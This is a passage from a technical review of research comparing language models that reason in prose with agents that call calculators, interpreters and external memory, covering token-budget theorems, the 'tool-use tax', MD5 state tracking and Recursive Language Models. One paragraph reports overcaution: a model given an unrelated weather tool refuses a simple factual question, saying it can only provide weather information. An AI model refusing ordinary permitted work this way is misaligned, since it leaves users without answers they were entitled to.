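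Lin and Xu's second theorem assumes a fixed budget for all the tokens in a run, including the prompt and everything that passes to and from the tool. They argue that for any budget, there is a problem size at which a model can no longer carry out an algorithm in prose but can still run it as a program. A Python loop takes a few dozen tokens whether it repeats ten times or ten million times, while the model has to write out every repetition when it calculates in prose.

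This is an advantage of an interpreter, but it depends on the program, the data and the answer all being short. In one of Lin and Xu's examples, a call of "a few tokens" solves a system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns. Such a system has a million coefficients. The call can be that short if they are in a file, but if the model has to type them, the call alone takes roughly a million tokens or more.

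A program can save text even when the model has to type in the data. Suppose that every tenth line of a 400-line stock log is a correction, and that a manager wants the stock levels after each one. Replaying the log from the start for each correction covers 10 + 20 + … + 400 lines, or 8,200 in total. At 20 tokens a line, a chain of thought needs 164,000 tokens, which is more than the 128,000 that current Claude models can produce in one request. Typing the log into a program takes about 8,000. If the manager wants only the final levels, a chain of thought needs just one replay, which also takes about 8,000 tokens. The program still does the arithmetic more reliably, but it no longer saves text. An interpreter saves text when the calculation is much longer than its input, or when the input is already stored outside the model.

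Lin and Xu extend the argument informally to external memory. They suggest that an agent could use more storage than its token budget would hold, with each access adding a small, fixed number of tokens. But filling n memory cells takes at least n accesses, so if each one passes through the model's text, the total number of tokens still grows with n. To stay within the budget, either a program has to loop over the cells outside the model's text, or the system has to delete old tool results as it goes.

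### How the theorems compare with experiments

Lin and Xu also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to use Python on 10,000 maths problems, and compared it with the original Qwen3-8B without tools. Responses could be up to 16,384 tokens long. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, on two years of the AIME, an American maths competition, and on 512 of the hardest problems from the Omni-MATH collection.

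| Test | Text only, 1 attempt | With Python, 1 attempt | Text only, 256 attempts | With Python, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gaps at 256 attempts are just two and three problems. The Omni-MATH result is stronger. Of its 512 problems, 15.4% were solved only by the tool-using model and 1.8% only by the text model.

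The tool-using model had extra training that the text model didn't, which could explain part of its lead on a single attempt but is less likely to explain its lead at 256 attempts. Earlier research found that reinforcement learning without tools tends to improve a model's first attempt but can leave it solving fewer problems over many attempts. The experiment tests the second theorem only indirectly, because Lin and Xu didn't vary the token budget to see whether the text model would catch up.

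Python helped even when a problem didn't look like a calculation. Lin and Xu had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate how far each Omni-MATH problem could be solved by a standard algorithm. On the lowest-rated problems, the tool-using model still led by about 9 points at 256 attempts. In one geometry problem, the model had to count the pairs of whole numbers up to 100 for which a certain polygon exists. It reduced the geometry to an equation by reasoning, then had Python check all 10,000 pairs. This example fits the second theorem well because the problem takes a few lines to state and the loop is short. Competition problems nearly always have small inputs, so the results are weaker evidence about long stock records.

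With a different training method, the model wrote its first code after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000 and ran code 3.3 times per problem instead of 1.3, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed about the same.

### Models with a fixed memory

Recurrent models, an alternative to transformers, compress the text into a fixed-size memory instead of looking back over all of it. State-space models such as Mamba are a recent type. The fixed memory reduces the compute needed to process long texts, but it also limits what the model can compute, however long a chain it writes. Transformers that can look back only a fixed number of tokens have the same limit.

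Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* that whether a tool removes that limit depends on the tool's memory. If the tool has only M possible states and a finite list of commands and replies, a model could do without it by adding about log₂ M bits to its own memory. A pocket calculator worked one key at a time would be such a tool. It might save a lot of effort, but a model with slightly more memory could do the same job unaided.

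With an unlimited tape, by contrast, a small recurrent model that can read a cell, write to it and move to the next can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, a property called Turing completeness. Zubić and colleagues illustrate the difference with the task of checking whether two strings of n bits are the same. Without a tool, the model needs a separate memory state for each of the 2ⁿ possible first strings, which is more than a million states for 20 bits. If two first strings left it in the same state, it could not tell which of them the second string matched. With a tape to store the first string, one small model can compare strings of any length, bit by bit. Zubić and colleagues leave open how much other unlimited tools, such as counters and stacks, would add.

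What a model can compute also depends on whether it can call the tool more than once. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) studied tasks in which the number of possible answers grows with the size of the problem, such as adding longer and longer numbers. They proved that a model with a fixed memory fails at these tasks once the problems are large enough if it has only a chain of thought, or only one tool call before it answers. Once the model starts its answer, the rest depends on what is in its memory, which is too small to distinguish all the possible answers. A model that can keep calling the tool can fetch each piece of information when it needs it.

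Malach and colleagues trained small models on worked examples of long addition with numbers of up to five digits. The models could move pointers along the text and read one digit at a time. Mamba then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly, while a transformer trained on the same examples failed on longer sums. After training on multiplication of numbers of up to 10 digits by a single digit, Mamba scored 100% at 1,000 digits, and a transformer called Pythia scored 79% at 20 digits. After training on logic puzzles with up to 10 parts, Mamba scored 98% on puzzles with 1,000 parts, and Pythia scored 5%.

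The researchers also gave Mamba a calculator that it could call once, by writing both numbers into the call. The model was perfect on five-digit sums but barely worked on longer ones, because it had to copy both numbers correctly before the calculator could add them. This is a practical example of the weakness in Lin and Xu's second theorem.

These models learned from examples the researchers had designed for each task, which a developer usually won't have. A coding test came closer to ordinary use. Mamba and Pythia learned to fix a bug in programs of up to 16 files, partly from the runs of an existing coding agent. When both learned from that agent, Pythia did better on small programs, with a success rate of over 90%. Mamba held up better on programs larger than any in the training data, but only if it had learned to edit a few files at a time and rerun the code. When it had learned to read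 every file first and then write all the edits at once, it failed on the larger programs.

### From possible to learned

In theory, transformers are more powerful than Mamba, yet they did worse on longer problems in most of these tests. Theorems about what a model can express show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) notes that much of the theoretical literature has studied whether such weights exist rather than whether training finds them.

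Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, studied what a transformer can learn from short chains and still do correctly in much longer ones. They proved that, in an idealised model of training with a fixed vocabulary and standard positional encodings, chains that are guaranteed to extend to longer problems can solve only problems in TC⁰. In this setting, the whole gain from TC⁰ to P disappears when the model has to learn its method from shorter examples.

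Copying text repeatedly and finding the last occurrence of something are the operations that cause trouble. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction depends on the second to find the machine's latest visit to a position on the tape. A chain of thought working through the bin log also needs it to distinguish the current level of A from earlier ones.

Kraus and colleagues found a way around both problems by changing how the chain is written. They gave each memory cell its own label and recorded each change as a move from an old value to a new one. In the bin log, this would mean writing "A: 35 to 25" instead of "A is 25". The model can then work out the current value by counting the changes into and out of each value, without having to find the most recent entry. They proved that, with an unlimited supply of labels, transformers can learn to imitate any Turing machine at any length. In tests, the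 new format helped small transformers handle longer problems than they had trained on. Using it in prompts also improved the results of three existing models, the largest of them Llama-3.3-70B. Someone who has to use a chain for stock records could try the same format with little effort.

Agents also face a gap between what is possible in principle and what they have learned to do. The proofs of Turing completeness assume that the model issues the right command every time, and Zubić and colleagues state that their results don't cover learning. Even a very low error rate can ruin a long run. Malach and colleagues trained Mamba with a pointer tool on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between rods, using up to 8 discs. With 12 discs, a solution takes more than 385,000 tokens, and one wrong token spoils it. All ten models got at least 99.75% of tokens right, but the best solved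 only 49% of the puzzles. A later section covers how errors build up, including a model in which they arise from attention.

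## Separating the gain from running a tool from the cost of calling it

A model with a calculator can score lower than the same model without one, even though the calculator's arithmetic is always correct. Adding a tool also changes the model's instructions, the format it writes in and the number of turns it takes, and any of these changes can cause errors. The difference between an agent's score and a chain-of-thought score combines these effects with the effect of the tool itself. To measure the tool's contribution separately, researchers have to change one thing at a time.

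### Matching the two sides

Both sides of a comparison need the same model, problems, settings and marking. Keeping the instructions the same is harder, because an agent's prompt has to explain its tools. Fan (2026) solved a similar problem in *Capacity, Not Format* by adding a third prompt. The first was an 82-character instruction to reason step by step. The second was a 1,774-character instruction to answer in JSON, a format that software can read easily, with a list of required contents such as the known values and a check of each step. The third required the same contents in ordinary prose. On hard competition maths, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% with the short prompt, 80.7% with the long prose prompt and 52.5% with the JSON prompt. The longer instructions therefore lowered the score by 8 points, and the JSON format lowered it by another 28.

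Much of Haiku's loss came from answers cut off by the token limit, so the token budgets also have to match. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that setting the same limit for each model call isn't enough, because agents make different numbers of calls. With a limit of 4,000 tokens per call, an agent that makes five calls can write 20,000 tokens, while a single-prompt chain can write only 4,000.

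A better measure is the total number of tokens, including those from failed runs, divided by the number of correct answers. On a set of hard exam questions, Zhou and colleagues found that an agent running the open model Gemma-4-31B wrote 0.6% fewer tokens than the model did alone. But it got 140 answers right instead of 164, so each correct answer took 16.5% more tokens. The cost in money can differ again, because each call sends the agent's earlier text back into the model, often at a discounted price. If an agent costs three times as much per problem as a chain, a fair comparison would be with a longer chain or a vote over three chains.

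An agent's budget also includes the number of tool calls it can make. When *MathConstraint* (2026) gave models Python for combinatorial problems, cutting the limit from eight rounds to four lowered accuracy by up to 37 points.

A comparison also needs a control, such as a dummy tool that accepts calls but returns nothing useful. In principle, the drop in accuracy when researchers add the dummy tool measures how much calling a tool hurts accuracy, and the rise when they replace it with a real one measures the gain from running the tool.

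### The tool-use tax study

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used a dummy tool in *Are Tools All We Need?* to investigate why agents did worse than chains of thought. They call the loss in performance from the calling protocol the "tool-use tax". They tested three models on 500 maths problems from GSM8K and 357 questions from HotpotQA. Each question also came in four versions with distracting sentences added. These sentences gave background on the topic, restated the facts, described someone else doing something similar, or added uncertain claims with words like "reportedly". For example, a problem about how many clips Natalia sold might include a sentence about Marcus selling clips to other customers.

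The agent's only tool for the maths problems was a calculator, but for HotpotQA it could also search for sentences, read them and compare values. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in each of the seven conditions, averaged over the original problems and the four altered versions.

| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, no tools | 85.44% | 91.40% | 90.72% |
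| Tool-style prompt, no tools | 84.84% | 78.56% | 86.76% |
| Agent with a dummy tool | 30.64% | 50.92% | 48.84% |
| Agent with a working tool | 52.08% | 75.76% | 76.60% |
| Working tool, but only one turn of calls | 47.72% | 75.88% | 72.88% |
| Tool that returns the problem's correct answer | 89.20% | 93.40% | 82.24% |
| Working tool, with distractors removed | 52.48% | 79.72% | 76.00% |

The top four rows add one part of the agent at a time, so Zhang and colleagues could write the gap between the agent and the chain of thought as a sum:

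agent − chain of thought = effect of prompt format + effect of calling protocol + effect of tool execution

For Qwen3-4B, this gives

(84.84 − 85.44) + (30.64 − 84.84) + (52.08 − 30.64) = −0.60 − 54.20 + 21.44 = −33.36 points.

The calculator won back 21 points, but only after the calling protocol had apparently cost 54. The other models had smaller gaps, and so did HotpotQA:

| Task and model | Prompt format | Calling protocol | Tool execution | Net |
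|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | −0.60 | −54.20 | +21.44 | −33.36 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | −12.84 | −27.64 | +24.84 | −15.64 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini | −3.96 | −37.92 | +27.76 | −14.12 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | −3.87 | −14.23 | +15.63 | −2.47 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | −0.17 | −1.91 | +0.96 | −1.12 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | −1.40 | −0.78 | +1.57 | −0.62 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that performance drops more on the maths because one wrong step spoils the steps after it, while on HotpotQA a model can often recover using partial evidence or its own knowledge. The dummy-tool scores support this, as Qwen3-32B scored 82.07% on HotpotQA when its tools returned nothing useful, so it seldom needed their results.

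The sum balances whatever the experiment measures, because the intermediate scores cancel out. The 54 points are the loss from the calling protocol only if nothing else that affects the score changed between the conditions.

### How much of the gain was new

To explain why the gain from running the calculator was smaller than the cost of calling it, Zhang and colleagues took the problems that the agent solved with a working tool but not with the dummy, and counted how many chain-of-thought prompting had also solved. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, this was 603 out of 673, or 89.6%. The overlap was 94.0% for Qwen3-32B and 95.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. They concluded that the calculator was mostly doing work that the models could do in writing.

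This overlap has to be compared with chain of thought's overall accuracy, however. Qwen3-4B's chain of thought solved 85.44% of all the problems, so an overlap of about 85% would be expected even if the calculator had helped on a random selection. The high overlap on GSM8K therefore mostly reflects how easy the problems were for chain of thought. The result is clearer on HotpotQA, where GPT-4.1-mini's chain of thought solved 87.06% of all the questions but only 56.1% of the 57 where the tools had helped. The tools were therefore especially useful on questions that chain of thought got wrong, although 57 questions is a small sample.

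The published percentages imply that, out of 2,500 GSM8K problems, Qwen3-4B solved 951 with chain of thought but not as an agent, and 117 as an agent but not with chain of thought, so the agent lost about eight problems for each one it gained.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to recover some of the lost problems with G-STEP, a small neural network that acts as a gate just before the agent gives its final answer. The gate either accepts the answer or makes the model recheck the evidence and call the calculator again. They trained it on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. The training mainly taught it to send the agent back when the agent was wrong and chain of thought was right. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 50.64% to 69.12%. A version that also made the model explain its plan in words reached 74.88%, which closed three-quarters of the gap to chain of thought. The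 best version closed 23% of the gap for Qwen3-32B and 5% for GPT-4.1-mini. Even with the gate, the agents scored below chain of thought for every model on both tasks.

The gate sent the agent back whenever it estimated at least a 5% chance that continuing was right. Zhang and colleagues didn't report what happens if the agent always has to check again, so the gain may have come from the second attempt itself rather than from when the gate required one. The extra gain from explaining the plan does suggest that Qwen3-4B had been calling the calculator without enough prior reasoning.

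### What caused the loss

The gap between chain-of-thought and agent scores exists even without distractors in the input, although Zhang and colleagues present it as a problem that appears with them. On the original problems, in the column they call "Base", GPT-4.1-mini got 93.2% right with a chain of thought and 75.4% as an agent, a gap of 17.8 points. With distractors, the gap was between 12.6 and 15.0 points. For Qwen3-4B it was 39.8 points without distractors and between 26.2 and 34.8 with them. Qwen3-32B's gap hardly changed. The distractors lowered the chain-of-thought scores by a few points and had no consistent effect on the agents, so on the whole they made the gap smaller. The agents' loss is therefore a more general problem than Zhang and colleagues suggest, and must have a cause other than distractors.

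One likely cause is the prompts. The chain-of-thought prompt told the model to write out its calculation first. The agent's prompt told it to use the calculator for all arithmetic, "do NOT compute in your head", and give the answer before the reasoning in its final response. Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that reasoning written after the answer doesn't help. Qwen3-4B's agent called the calculator only 1.41 times per problem on average, so it often had to fit the whole calculation into one expression. The tool-style prompt barely hurt this model's performance when it had no tool to call, perhaps because it could still work through the problem in writing.

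Fan found direct evidence that forcing a model to call a function can keep it from reasoning first. GPT-4o-mini scored 60% on hard maths problems with a chain of thought, but only 10% when it had to submit its answer through a function that did no calculation. The model filled in the call without reasoning first, and typically wrote 328 tokens instead of 752. When the call was optional, GPT-4o-mini used it on only 8 of 100 problems and scored 57%. The larger GPT-4o wrote reasoning alongside its call in 70 of 100 responses and scored 57%, about the same as with a chain of thought.

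The format alone can also lower accuracy, which may partly explain Qwen3-32B's 12.84-point loss from the tool-style prompt. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked models for answers in JSON and three other formats. Qwen3-32B lost an average of 5.8 points on three reasoning tests, even when no software enforced the format. Across the models tested, reasoning first and formatting the answer afterwards recovered most of the loss. Three of the four commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost nothing on average, so Haiku's large loss in Fan's tests probably comes more from the long list of required fields and the token limit than from JSON itself.

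Whether a model has practised the calling format matters too. *AgentArch* (Bogavelli, Subramani and Sharma, 2025) compared ordinary function calls with ReAct on two office tasks. Function calls generally did better, so ReAct's written reasoning didn't make up for an unfamiliar format. With ReAct, most of the models sometimes named tools or inputs that didn't exist, while only one of them did so with function calls. However, *Natural Language Tools* (2025) reports that letting models choose tools in plain language raised tool-call accuracy from 69.1% to 87.5%. Those figures cover only the calls, so they don't show how many problems the models would have gone on to solve.

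The dummy tool also makes the cost of calling look larger than it is. Suppose an agent working on the bin problem asks the calculator for 20 + 12 and gets nothing useful back. If it follows its prompt, it can't do the sum itself. Zhang and colleagues' method would count the wrong answer as a cost of the protocol, although a working calculator would have returned 32. The method would then overstate the gain from the working tool, because that gain includes fixing errors the dummy caused. For Qwen3-4B, both the 54.20-point loss and the 21.44-point gain are probably too large for this reason. Their total, a loss of 32.76 points, doesn't depend on the dummy, so it is a more reliable estimate of how the model's score changed between a tool-style prompt with no tool and a working calculator.

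Using the tool lowers accuracy somewhat even when the calculation is correct. When the calculator returned the right answer to the whole problem, GPT-4.1-mini still got 17.76% of the problems wrong, almost twice its error rate with a chain of thought. A bad expression or an arithmetic error can't explain those failures, because the correct answer was already in the context window.

### Code interpreters and stronger models

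Qwen3-32B solved 94.0% of the original GSM8K problems with a chain of thought, so even a perfect tool could have added only 6 points. If calling the tool lowered accuracy by more than that, the net effect would be a loss. The problems are also short, the agent had no interpreter for running longer programs, and all three models were small or old by late 2026.

*TIDE-Bench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested both of the same Qwen3 models, along with GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems with and without a Python interpreter. The losses almost disappeared. With the tool, Qwen3-4B scored 2.8 points lower, Qwen3-32B 1.8 lower and GPT-5 0.8 lower, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.6 higher. But using Python was optional, and these models rarely did. Across six datasets, Qwen3-4B called it about once in every 77 questions. The models could also write up to 4,096 tokens with tools but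 only 2,048 without. The results suggest that offering an interpreter for easy maths does little harm, but they give little evidence of how much using one lowers scores.

Even an unused tool can lower accuracy. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level math problems, GPT-5.4 fell from 68.4% to 60.0% when it had tools, although it called them too rarely for bad calls to explain the drop. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when six models were given tools that were related to simple questions but didn't help answer them. Correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool on only 7.8% of questions. For example, it could name the instrument that measures wind speed, but when it had a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Adding a one-sentence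 instruction about the tool's scope raised its score to 64.4%. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-OSS 20B were almost unaffected, so the weakness is specific to certain models.

General-purpose agent software can also lower the scores of newer models. Zhou and colleagues ran three open models from 2026 in three such programs and compared the results with each model's direct answers. Qwen3.5-27B did worse in all three programs on all five question-answering tests, while Gemma-4-31B did better on all five in a program called ZeroClaw. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Qwen solved 8 to 13 more in each program that it had missed when answering directly, but got 18 to 36 wrong that it had previously solved.

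Zhou and colleagues also kept the agent software but removed its tool descriptions. Accuracy fell in three of four tests with one program, ZeroClaw, but rose in three of four with another, OpenCode. In OpenCode, the model Kimi-K2.6 attempted each of 30 competition maths problems four times. It got 104 of 120 attempts right with tools and 116 of 120 without, though it solved all 30 problems at least once with tools and only 29 without. Removing the descriptions also shortened the prompt, so this test can't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of their instructions.

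The results change when a problem needs a lot of exact calculation. In *MathConstraint*, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 18.5% to 70.5% when it could run Python. These tests didn't use extended thinking, so a longer chain of thought might have provided part of that gain.

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested models with a high level of reasoning. They built puzzles around a hidden logical formula. The model gets the terms of the formula found so far and 32 rows of 0s and 1s, each labelled with the formula's output. To find the next term, it has to work out what the known terms contribute to each row, cancel that out and identify the three variables that explain what is left. With 127 known terms, a model may have to check up to 4,064 combinations of term and row (127 × 32). A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being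 right.

With 15 known terms and no tools, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 10 puzzles and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 6. With 127 known terms, each solved only 3 out of 100. When they could write and run code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 50 out of 50 and Opus 4.8 solved 49 out of 50. Any loss from having to call the interpreter was tiny compared with the gain from running code.

The control in this experiment avoids the problem with the dummy calculator because the models knew that the tool was off. Koplow and colleagues first had two small Qwen3 reasoning models find a term by writing and running a program. They left the program and its output in the context window, told the models that they could no longer run code, and gave them data for the next term. The models got at most 0.4% right, about the same as guessing, and three chances to revise didn't help. Reading a working program didn't help the models without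 an interpreter to run it. A larger token budget can't explain the gain either. In tests of small models with 31 known terms, total token use was at most about 35% higher with the interpreter than without it, and the larger of the small models often used fewer tokens with it.

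## Tests of memory, with state kept in the text or outside it

An agent can call tools hundreds of times and still keep all its data in its own text. Suppose an agent works through the bin log with a calculator. It computes 32 − 10, gets back 22, and the new level of A is then stored only in the context window. If the agent instead runs `a = a - 10` in a Python session that keeps its variables, the interpreter stores the level of A, and the model can move on to the next line without reading the number.

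Giving a model tools may therefore add nothing to its memory. The GSM8K agent in the tool-use tax study had a calculator but nowhere to store a result, so its scores don't measure the effect of external memory.

### Carrying four numbers through 196 tool calls

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) tested how well a model can carry exact values in its context window when tools do all the calculation. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, work out MD5 digests. MD5 is a published procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit number, the digest. One wrong bit along the way changes the digest completely, so a model can't guess the digest.

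MD5 keeps four numbers, a, b, c and d, each 32 bits long (up to ten decimal digits). For a short text, it updates them in 64 rounds. Each round combines the four numbers with a constant and a piece of the text to produce one new number, and then rotates the set:

(a, b, c, d) becomes (d, new number, b, c).

Each round took three tool calls: one to look up the constants, one to combine b, c and d, and one to calculate the new number. With two calls to set up and two to finish, a full run takes 2 + 64 × 3 + 2 = 196 calls. The tools stored nothing between calls, so in every round the model had to copy eight numbers of up to ten digits into its calls, or 512 numbers in a full run, and do the rotation itself.

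When the hosting company Fireworks ran the model, 21 of 34 completed runs (62%) gave the right digest. Another 71 logged runs on Fireworks gave no digest. The researchers had aborted some of these during development, but others were real failures in which the model got stuck in loops or stopped early. Counting all 105 runs as attempts would put the success rate at 20%, so a fair figure lies between 20% and 62%. On a second host, Groq, the model completed only two runs and got both wrong.

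Part of the difference between hosts may come from how they treat the model's reasoning, which the model writes in a separate channel from its replies and tool calls. Some hosts send the reasoning back to the model on the next turn, while others reject it. When Pai and Xian left it out, the model lost track within the first 12 to 24 calls. This also usually happened when they moved the same words into the model's visible replies. They conclude that the model uses the reasoning channel as its working memory. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI trained the model with its reasoning in that channel, so a history in any other layout is unfamiliar. Pai and Xian give no success rates for these variations, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

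Pai and Xian also compared each call with the correct sequence and found that the most common new error was in the rotation. If the model puts one number in the wrong place, every later round starts from bad data. In another repeated error, seven long runs jumped from round 39 to round 48, which none of the successful runs did. They also mention a run that finished after 172 calls, exactly the number left when a run skips eight rounds of three calls each.

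External memory would prevent most of these mistakes. In Python, `a, b, c, d = d, new, b, c` does the rotation, and a loop can do all 64 rounds in one tool call. The experiment measures what a model can hold in its text, but it isn't a sensible way to calculate a hash. Pai and Xian expect that a tool for saving and reloading the four numbers would make the model much more reliable, but they didn't test one.

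In another version, they replaced the tools with a second copy of gpt-oss-120b, which worked out each call in writing three times and took a vote. The two copies produced correct digests without an exact calculator, although Pai and Xian again give no success rate. A model can therefore work through a real hash function in writing, which it could not do with the random oracle in Lin and Xu's proof. The second copy's typical mistake was subtracting the wrong multiple of 2³² when reducing a sum to 32 bits. Voting fixed most of these mistakes. But when the first copy had carried a number forward wrongly, correcting all the arithmetic didn't save the run, so memory was the harder part of the task.

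Both authors work at Leanmcp.com, whose name refers to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. They argue that a model can run long, exact procedures without a hand-written program to control it, a conclusion that may suit their company's business. They describe their counts as provisional.

### How accuracy falls as the text grows

In the MD5 task, the model mostly needs a few numbers it has just received. Other tasks depend on nearly every line of a long input. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of such tasks, usually written OOLONG. In its synthetic half, the model gets a long list of short texts, each with a date and a user number. It has to answer questions such as which category is most common, or which user wrote the most texts in one category. The list doesn't give each text's category, so the model has to work it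 out.

Each text is easy to categorise on its own. The researchers removed any that two fairly weak models both got wrong. When the answer is a number, the score is 0.75 to the power of the error, so a count off by one earns 0.75 and a count off by two about 0.56.

Scores fell sharply as the input grew, and at 128,000 tokens most of the models scored below 50 out of 100. Bertsch and colleagues found that the difficulty was in picking out the relevant texts and combining the results, not in categorising the texts.

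More reasoning didn't solve the problem. The small model GPT-5-nano did better at high effort than at low effort on shorter lists, but the advantage disappeared beyond 64,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 scored below random guessing on the synthetic half. It often ran out of room while trying to categorise every text in writing, and 56.3% of the 2,400 sampled traces contained no answer. This is a practical case of the limit in Lin and Xu's second theorem, since every repetition has to be written out in a chain of thought.

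The loss also depends on how much work the text requires. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) compared three tasks at different lengths. The first, finding one phrase hidden in unrelated text, takes the same amount of reasoning at any length. In the second, OOLONG, the work grows in proportion to the length. For the third, OOLONG-Pairs, they wrote questions whose answers list every pair of entries that meets some condition, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. GPT-5 could still find the phrase in very long texts. Its OOLONG score fell as the text grew, and its OOLONG-Pairs score was already down to 0.1 out of 100 at 32,000 tokens. A model's success at finding one phrase in a long text is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle a stock log, where almost every line affects the answer.

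### Recursive Language Models

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab proposed keeping the long text out of the context window altogether. A Recursive Language Model, or RLM, is an ordinary language model in the following loop:

1. Software stores the whole prompt as a variable in a Python session. It tells the model how long the prompt is and shows it a short opening extract.
2. The model writes code to inspect the prompt, search it or cut it into pieces.
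3. The code can call a language model on any piece, any number of times, and store the replies in variables.
4. The software runs the code, keeps the variables, and shows the model only a short extract of what the code prints.
5. The model writes more code until it has a final answer, which can itself be a variable.

Suppose a warehouse has 4,000 notes from its staff, and a manager wants to know how many report damaged goods. A search for the word "damaged" would miss a note that a crate "arrived crushed". An RLM could write this instead:

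```python
damaged = 0
for note in context.splitlines():
    reply = llm_query("Does this note report damaged goods? "
                      "Answer yes or no.\n" + note)
    if reply.lower().startswith("yes"):
        damaged += 1
```

Each call handles one note, and Python keeps the count.

The recursion depth determines what the code can call. At depth 0, it can't call a model. At depth 1, it can call an ordinary model, and at depth 2, it can call another RLM with its own Python session.

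The main tests used GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering calls made by the code. They covered 50 OOLONG questions on texts of 131,000 tokens and 20 OOLONG-Pairs questions on texts of 32,000 tokens. The table gives scores out of 100, with the average cost per question in brackets where the researchers measured it. The compaction agent summarises its context whenever the window fills. OpenCode and Claude Code are coding agents, and Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.1 instead of GPT-5.

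| Method | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| CodeAct with a search tool | 38.0 ($0.61) | 24.7 ($0.75) |
| CodeAct with calls to a model | 40.0 ($0.85) | 28.4 ($1.11) |
| Compaction agent | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| OpenCode, text in the prompt | 32.0 | 3.1 |
| OpenCode, text in a file | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude Code, text in a file | 48.0 ($0.98) | 6.5 ($2.99) |
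| RLM, depth 0 | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| RLM, depth 1 | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| RLM, depth 2 | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

All these texts fit in GPT-5's context window of 272,000 tokens, so a lack of input space doesn't explain the RLM's lead. On OOLONG, the 12-point lead at depth 1 amounts to only about six questions. The lead on OOLONG-Pairs is far too large to be chance. Part of it may arise because the answer is a long list of pairs, which GPT-5 alone has to write out in full but an RLM can build in Python.

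Storing the text outside the model, without letting the code call a model (depth 0), raised the score on OOLONG-Pairs from 0.1 to 43.9. Adding model calls raised it another 14 points. On OOLONG, depth 0 did worse than GPT-5 alone. That task requires categorising each entry by its meaning, and code that can't call a model tends to rely on keywords.

CodeAct is a useful comparison because it could also run code and, in one version, call a model. But the text was in its context window, so its code could work on a passage only if the model copied it into the program.

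At depth 1, an RLM cost on average about three times as much as GPT-5 alone on OOLONG and twice as much on OOLONG-Pairs. A few very expensive runs raised these averages, and the median RLM run cost less than the median GPT-5 run.

An ordinary coding agent with files can do as well as an RLM at finding information. BrowseComp-Plus is a set of research questions that came with 6 to 11 million tokens of documents, too many for GPT-5 alone to take in. The RLM scored 91.3 at depth 1, and OpenCode scored 94.0 with the documents in a file.

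### Tests of the same method by other researchers

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) tested RLMs with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. The phrase-finding task was the same kind that had been easy for GPT-5.

| Task and model | Model alone | RLM, depth 1 | RLM, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a phrase, DeepSeek v3.2 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Find a phrase, Kimi K2 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
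| OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| OOLONG, Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

The RLM made simple retrieval worse and much slower. DeepSeek's average time to find a phrase rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3 at depth 1 and 344.5 at depth 2. In one depth 2 run, the model had to find "magic numbers" hidden in the text, but it answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead of searching the text.

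DeepSeek's gain on OOLONG is misleading. According to Wang's debugging notes, the model alone had found the answers but gave them inside long explanations, which the scoring software marked as wrong. Formatting also hurt some of the RLM runs. Kimi K2 sometimes returned a Python `print` statement instead of the answer it was supposed to print. These errors come from the calling protocol and don't show that the text was harder to use from a variable.

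Wang ran each test once, on 20 questions, so a single question is worth five points. The OOLONG texts were at most about 65,000 tokens long, half the length of those in the original tests, so Kimi K2's losses don't rule out a gain on longer texts.

The original experiments also suggest that extra depth helps only some models. GPT-5's scores rose with depth, but the OOLONG score of the open model Qwen3-Coder fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab attribute the drop to the model's frequent syntax errors, which spread when each call starts another program.

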